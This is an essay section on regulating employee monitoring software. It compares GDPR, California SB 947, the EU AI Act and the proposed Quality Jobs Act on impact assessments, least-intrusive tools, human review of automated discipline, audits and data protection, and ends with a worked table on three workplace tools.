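The GDPR requires an assessment when a use of data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and regulators consider systematic monitoring of employees likely to qualify. California's privacy regulations require larger businesses to assess software that uses systematic observation to infer things such as an employee's performance or health. Their stated goal is to restrict or prohibit a use of data if the privacy risks outweigh the benefits. The AI Act adds little because only public bodies and some private firms, such as lenders, must assess how a high-risk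 system affects fundamental rights, so a private warehouse usually doesn't have to.

Employers carry out these assessments themselves, workers often have no right to read them, and there is little evidence on how often they lead employers to abandon a tool. The University of Oxford's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) proposes making them annual, which would help when a supplier adds features in an update. Showing a draft to workers' representatives before buying the tool would probably help more, since the representatives may know that an alternative the employer rejected is practical.

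The employer should then choose the least intrusive tool that serves the purpose. Molnar's comparison of products includes both keystroke logging, which records everything a person types, including passwords and private messages, and keystroke activity tracking, which records only that the person is typing. An employer that wants to know whether a remote worker is at her desk doesn't need keystroke logging. An all-or-nothing consent form doesn't let her choose the milder tool, so the employer has to choose it.

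### A real alternative

Wherever possible, workers who don't want the tool should have an alternative that is just as quick and doesn't affect their pay, shifts or prospects. This is the only safeguard that directly reduces what workers lose by refusing. It doesn't remove the embarrassment of refusing, though, and telling people that they could refuse made little difference in Sommers and Bohns's phone experiments. An employer should therefore make the badge or PIN the default and let workers who prefer the scanner enrol online, away from their supervisors. Supervisors shouldn't be able to look up who has enrolled.

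California's privacy regulations give employees a weaker safeguard, the right to opt out of having software alone decide matters such as promotion or dismissal. But an employer needn't offer the opt-out if employees can appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. Those employees can dispute the result but can't keep their data out of the system.

For some tools, such as a camera over a warehouse gate, the employer can't offer an alternative and has to rely more heavily on the other safeguards.

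### What the software may infer and keep

The employer should use monitoring data only for the stated purpose and give access only to people who need it for that purpose. Otherwise, a worker who agreed to one use may end up supplying data for several others.

The final text of SB 947, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to use an automated decision system to infer characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as religion or disability, or to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. An earlier version banned all systems that try to predict employees' future behaviour, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). The narrower wording may let an employer predict who will join a union, as long as it takes no adverse action against them.

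Deciding when to delete monitoring data is difficult because a dismissed worker may need it to prove that the software was wrong. California's civil rights regulations require employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years, and the AI Act will require them to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. A sensible compromise is to delete routine readings within days but keep the records behind a disputed decision, with access limited to the people handling the dispute.

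Biometric templates need more protection because a worker can't change her fingerprint. The employer can avoid holding the templates by storing each one on a chip in the worker's badge. When she arrives, she presents her badge and her finger, the scanner compares the finger with the template, and only the result goes to payroll. A thief would then have to steal badges one at a time. In 2019, by contrast, security researchers found an unprotected online database belonging to Suprema, a supplier of access systems, which by their count held the fingerprint data of more than a million people.

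France's data protection regulator prefers biometric templates that stay under the worker's control, and expects an employer that wants a central database to justify it. Storing the template on a badge doesn't work for someone who keeps losing her badge, but a phone that checks her fingerprint itself might.

### What the maker owes

An employer can't configure a feature that the maker left out, or disclose data sharing that it doesn't know about. Makers should therefore ship their tools with location tracking off outside working hours, a separate off switch for each kind of data, and a delete function that also erases backed-up copies. They should also list every outside company that receives data. An honest supplier could easily publish this list, but most of the nine monitoring apps that Kaplan and colleagues tested came without one.

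The EU already has a model for such design duties. New lorries and cars must have a system that warns drowsy drivers, and makers must build it to delete the data immediately after processing and never pass it to third parties. The rule does not cover cameras that fleets add later.

The employer is responsible for choosing the tool, deciding which features to switch on, training the managers who use the results, and telling workers what the tool does. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to remain responsible even when an outside vendor supplies the software, and want vendors to be accountable for flawed systems too. Without such a rule, an employer that dismisses a worker could blame the software, while the vendor blames the employer's settings.

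The AI Act puts most of the burden on the makers of high-risk systems, who will have to manage risks, document how each system works, design it for human oversight and test its accuracy. Pape (2026) notes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that employers have fewer duties under the Act, mainly to inform workers beforehand and ensure human oversight. Makers of employment systems can usually certify their own compliance.

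### When a score leads to discipline

Workers who agree to be monitored haven't agreed to lose their jobs because of a software error, so they need a person to review serious decisions and a way to appeal. The GDPR allows people to consent explicitly to a fully automated decision, but still gives them a right to human intervention afterwards.

Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person can't confirm it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive a written notice that names someone to contact and explains that she can ask for a description of her data.

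This review could easily become a formality, because the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. The pharmacist Lannie Duong often worked through interpreters, so her calls ran long. A reviewer who rechecked the call log would find the same number of minutes and could confirm the score without learning about the interpreters. A June 2026 version of the bill would have required an independent investigation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026).

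The boundary between "solely" and "primarily" is also unclear. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* made this criticism of a similar bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, and SB 947 keeps the distinction. An employer might even claim that the software merely informed its decision, and so owe the worker neither a review nor a notice. The law partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system.

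California's privacy regulations define human involvement more strictly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But software that only assists such a reviewer falls outside the rules on automated decisions, so employers have a reason to exaggerate how much their reviewers do.

Human reviewers with the authority to overrule an AI tool may still defer to it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of varying quality on job applications. Recruiters with the more accurate system put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the poorer one. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to cut off several drivers was little more than symbolic.

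A better procedure would let the worker explain herself before the reviewer decides, and would give the reviewer evidence other than the score. A different person should hear any appeal, and the employer should delay the penalty until the appeal is over unless someone's safety is at risk. The employer should also publish how often its reviewers overrule the software, since reviewers who never do so in a thousand cases probably aren't examining the cases closely.

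SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, so an employer could still let software cut a worker's overtime without a review under that law. The EU's platform directive covers a broader range of decisions but protects only people who work through platforms. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes their rights to human review of significant decisions and to contest those that affect working conditions.

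### Checks from outside, and protection for people who complain

An outside auditor can test whether the tool works, whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and where the data goes. Few workers could run these tests before consenting, and an employer has little incentive to look for faults in a tool it has already paid for.

New York City's experience shows that a law requiring audits may not produce many. Since 2023, employers there have had to publish a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders couldn't tell because employers decided for themselves whether the law applied. A public register of monitoring tools would make it easier to see who had skipped an audit.

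California's legislature passed a bill in August 2026 to create a register of AI auditors, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). The register could help employers find a qualified auditor, but the auditor would still need access to the software and protection from losing the contract for reporting problems.

Workers also need protection when they refuse, appeal or report a fault. SB 947 bars employers from retaliating against employees who use their rights under it, and lets the Labor Commissioner order temporary relief to preserve the status quo during an investigation. This could help a worker who can't afford to wait for a ruling. But the law doesn't give workers a right to refuse monitoring, so a packer who won't use a scanner wouldn't be protected. The $500 penalty per violation is small compared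 with the cost of losing a job.

### What the Quality Jobs Act may add

Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November 2026 that the European Commission hoped to adopt its proposal for a Quality Jobs Act in early December. It had apparently not done so by 5 December. Despite its name, the Act is still only a proposal. If the Commission adopts it, Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, and governments might then need years to write it into national law.

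The European Commission's plan for a Quality Jobs Act has five parts. The part on algorithmic management would make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring, according to the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The other four cover health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reports that the Commission has promised Parliament a legislative act, but DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* says the Commission had not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several instruments.

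The European Parliament asked in December 2025 for a directive covering transparency, human oversight, data protection and consultation. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* reports that members want workers to know what data these systems collect and when they make automated decisions. The European Trade Union Confederation fears that the Commission will settle for non-binding measures, and says in a statement on the website of industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, that only binding legislation will bring the necessary change.

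The most useful addition would be to cover software that isn't AI. Stan points out that most of the tools in the OECD's survey are not AI, so the AI Act may not apply to them. A worker wrongly scored as slow needs an appeal just as much whether the score came from a simple formula or a neural network. SB 947 avoids much of this problem because its definition includes statistical modelling and data analytics.

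### Cost and flexibility

Employers object that such rules are expensive and hard to fit to different businesses. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and potential penalties. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes SB 947's duties as a new layer on existing regulations. In Europe, BusinessEurope (2026), the main employers' federation, argues that quality jobs result from competitiveness and, according to Pape, warns against excessive regulation.

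The National Employment Law Project (NELP), an American workers' rights group, thinks current rules are far too weak. Its agenda, set out in *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), calls for direct rules on monitoring software, with extra protection where employers use it to set pay or discipline people. It also calls for stronger general laws on safety, scheduling and the right to organise, and support for unions. The paper cites reporting on workers, including a therapist and a hospice chaplain, whose productivity scores often misjudged how much work they did. Better data security wouldn't have helped the chaplain, because the score measured the wrong thing.

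Legislators have already made concessions to employers. The final SB 947 requires notice only after a decision, since Newsom had called the advance notice in the 2025 bill overly burdensome. An employer that gives this notice is also excused from most similar notices under other state laws, though not from the privacy agency's regulations. These changes reduce paperwork, but a worker who first learns about the software when it gets her fired can no longer change how she works or ask for a different measure.

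Human review is probably cheaper than critics suggest. If a company with 1,000 workers disciplines 100 of them a year based on its monitoring software, and each review takes two hours at $50 an hour, the reviews would cost $10,000 a year, or $10 per worker. Cost is a stronger objection to making a small firm pay for an outside audit of a simple time clock. Regulators could require audits only for tools that affect pay, discipline or health, and let one audit of a standard product cover every small firm that uses it with the same settings.

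### Three tools against the list

The table applies the safeguards to a warehouse fingerprint clock, a camera that detects drowsy lorry drivers, and a voluntary app that uses wristband data to score workers' stress.

| Safeguard | Fingerprint clock | Driver fatigue camera | Stress app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and need | Passes if false clocking-in is a real problem | Passes on long or night routes | Doubtful, since the score may not measure stress |
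| Impact assessment | Short, unless there is a central database | Full, including false alarms | Full, because it uses health data |
| Least intrusive means | Fails as a compulsory scan if a PIN works as well | Passes if it analyses images in the cab and keeps no video | Fails if an anonymous survey would tell the employer enough |
| Equal alternative | A PIN or badge | Hard to provide on risky routes | Not using the app |
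| Limits on data | Hours only, with deletion when the worker leaves | Alerts only, with no use in performance scores | Only the worker sees her score |
| Security | Template on a badge or phone | Processing inside the vehicle | Data stays on her phone |
| Human review and appeal | For disputed hours | Before any discipline or loss of work | No decision may use the score |
| Outside audit | Tests recognition errors and deletion | Tests accuracy for drivers with glasses or heavy eyelids | Tests accuracy and hidden sharing |
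| No retaliation | Supervisors don't see who uses a PIN | Drivers can report tiredness safely | Managers don't know who joined |

The fingerprint clock is acceptable only if workers can choose not to use it. France's regulator has refused since 2012 to accept biometric clocks for recording working hours, but the newest laws would do little to stop employers from making the scan compulsory. SB 947 excludes "identity and access management tools", and the AI Act doesn't count a system as high-risk biometrics if it only confirms that someone is who they claim to be. Workers can still consent to using the scanner, as long as those who prefer a PIN are no worse off.

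The camera has the strongest case for being compulsory, but its limits need to be set carefully. In a study published in 2017, Michael Fitzharris and colleagues analysed data from a commercial truck fleet in Australia. Alarms to the driver alone were associated with a 66% drop in fatigue events, compared with 95% when the company also received an immediate alert. One of the researchers worked for a maker of such systems, and the study counted detected fatigue, not crashes. Still, the result suggests that a dispatcher should get an alert and be able to order a rest break.

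The dispatcher doesn't need the video, and the company shouldn't use alerts to rank its drivers. If drivers expect punishment for being tired, they have a reason to cover the lens or hide their fatigue. A driver can't reasonably veto an alarm that protects other people on the road, but his consent should decide whether the company keeps clips for training. He might also want to save a clip himself, to show after a crash that he was awake.

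The stress app fails if the employer sees the scores, and in the EU the AI Act's emotion ban would apply even if workers consented. The scientific evidence for the scores is also weak. A 2025 study by Björn Siepe and colleagues followed 781 students who wore a Garmin smartwatch for three months. For most of them, the watch's stress score had little or no relation to the stress they reported.

A private version is easier to defend, although the EU ban might not allow an employer to supply it. The worker would install the app herself, the scores would stay on her phone, and the employer would pay for the subscription without learning who had claimed it. Her consent could then justify most of what the app does, because she could refuse without penalty and without her employer knowing. She would still need to be told accurately how unreliable the scores are, and the app's maker must not sell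 them.
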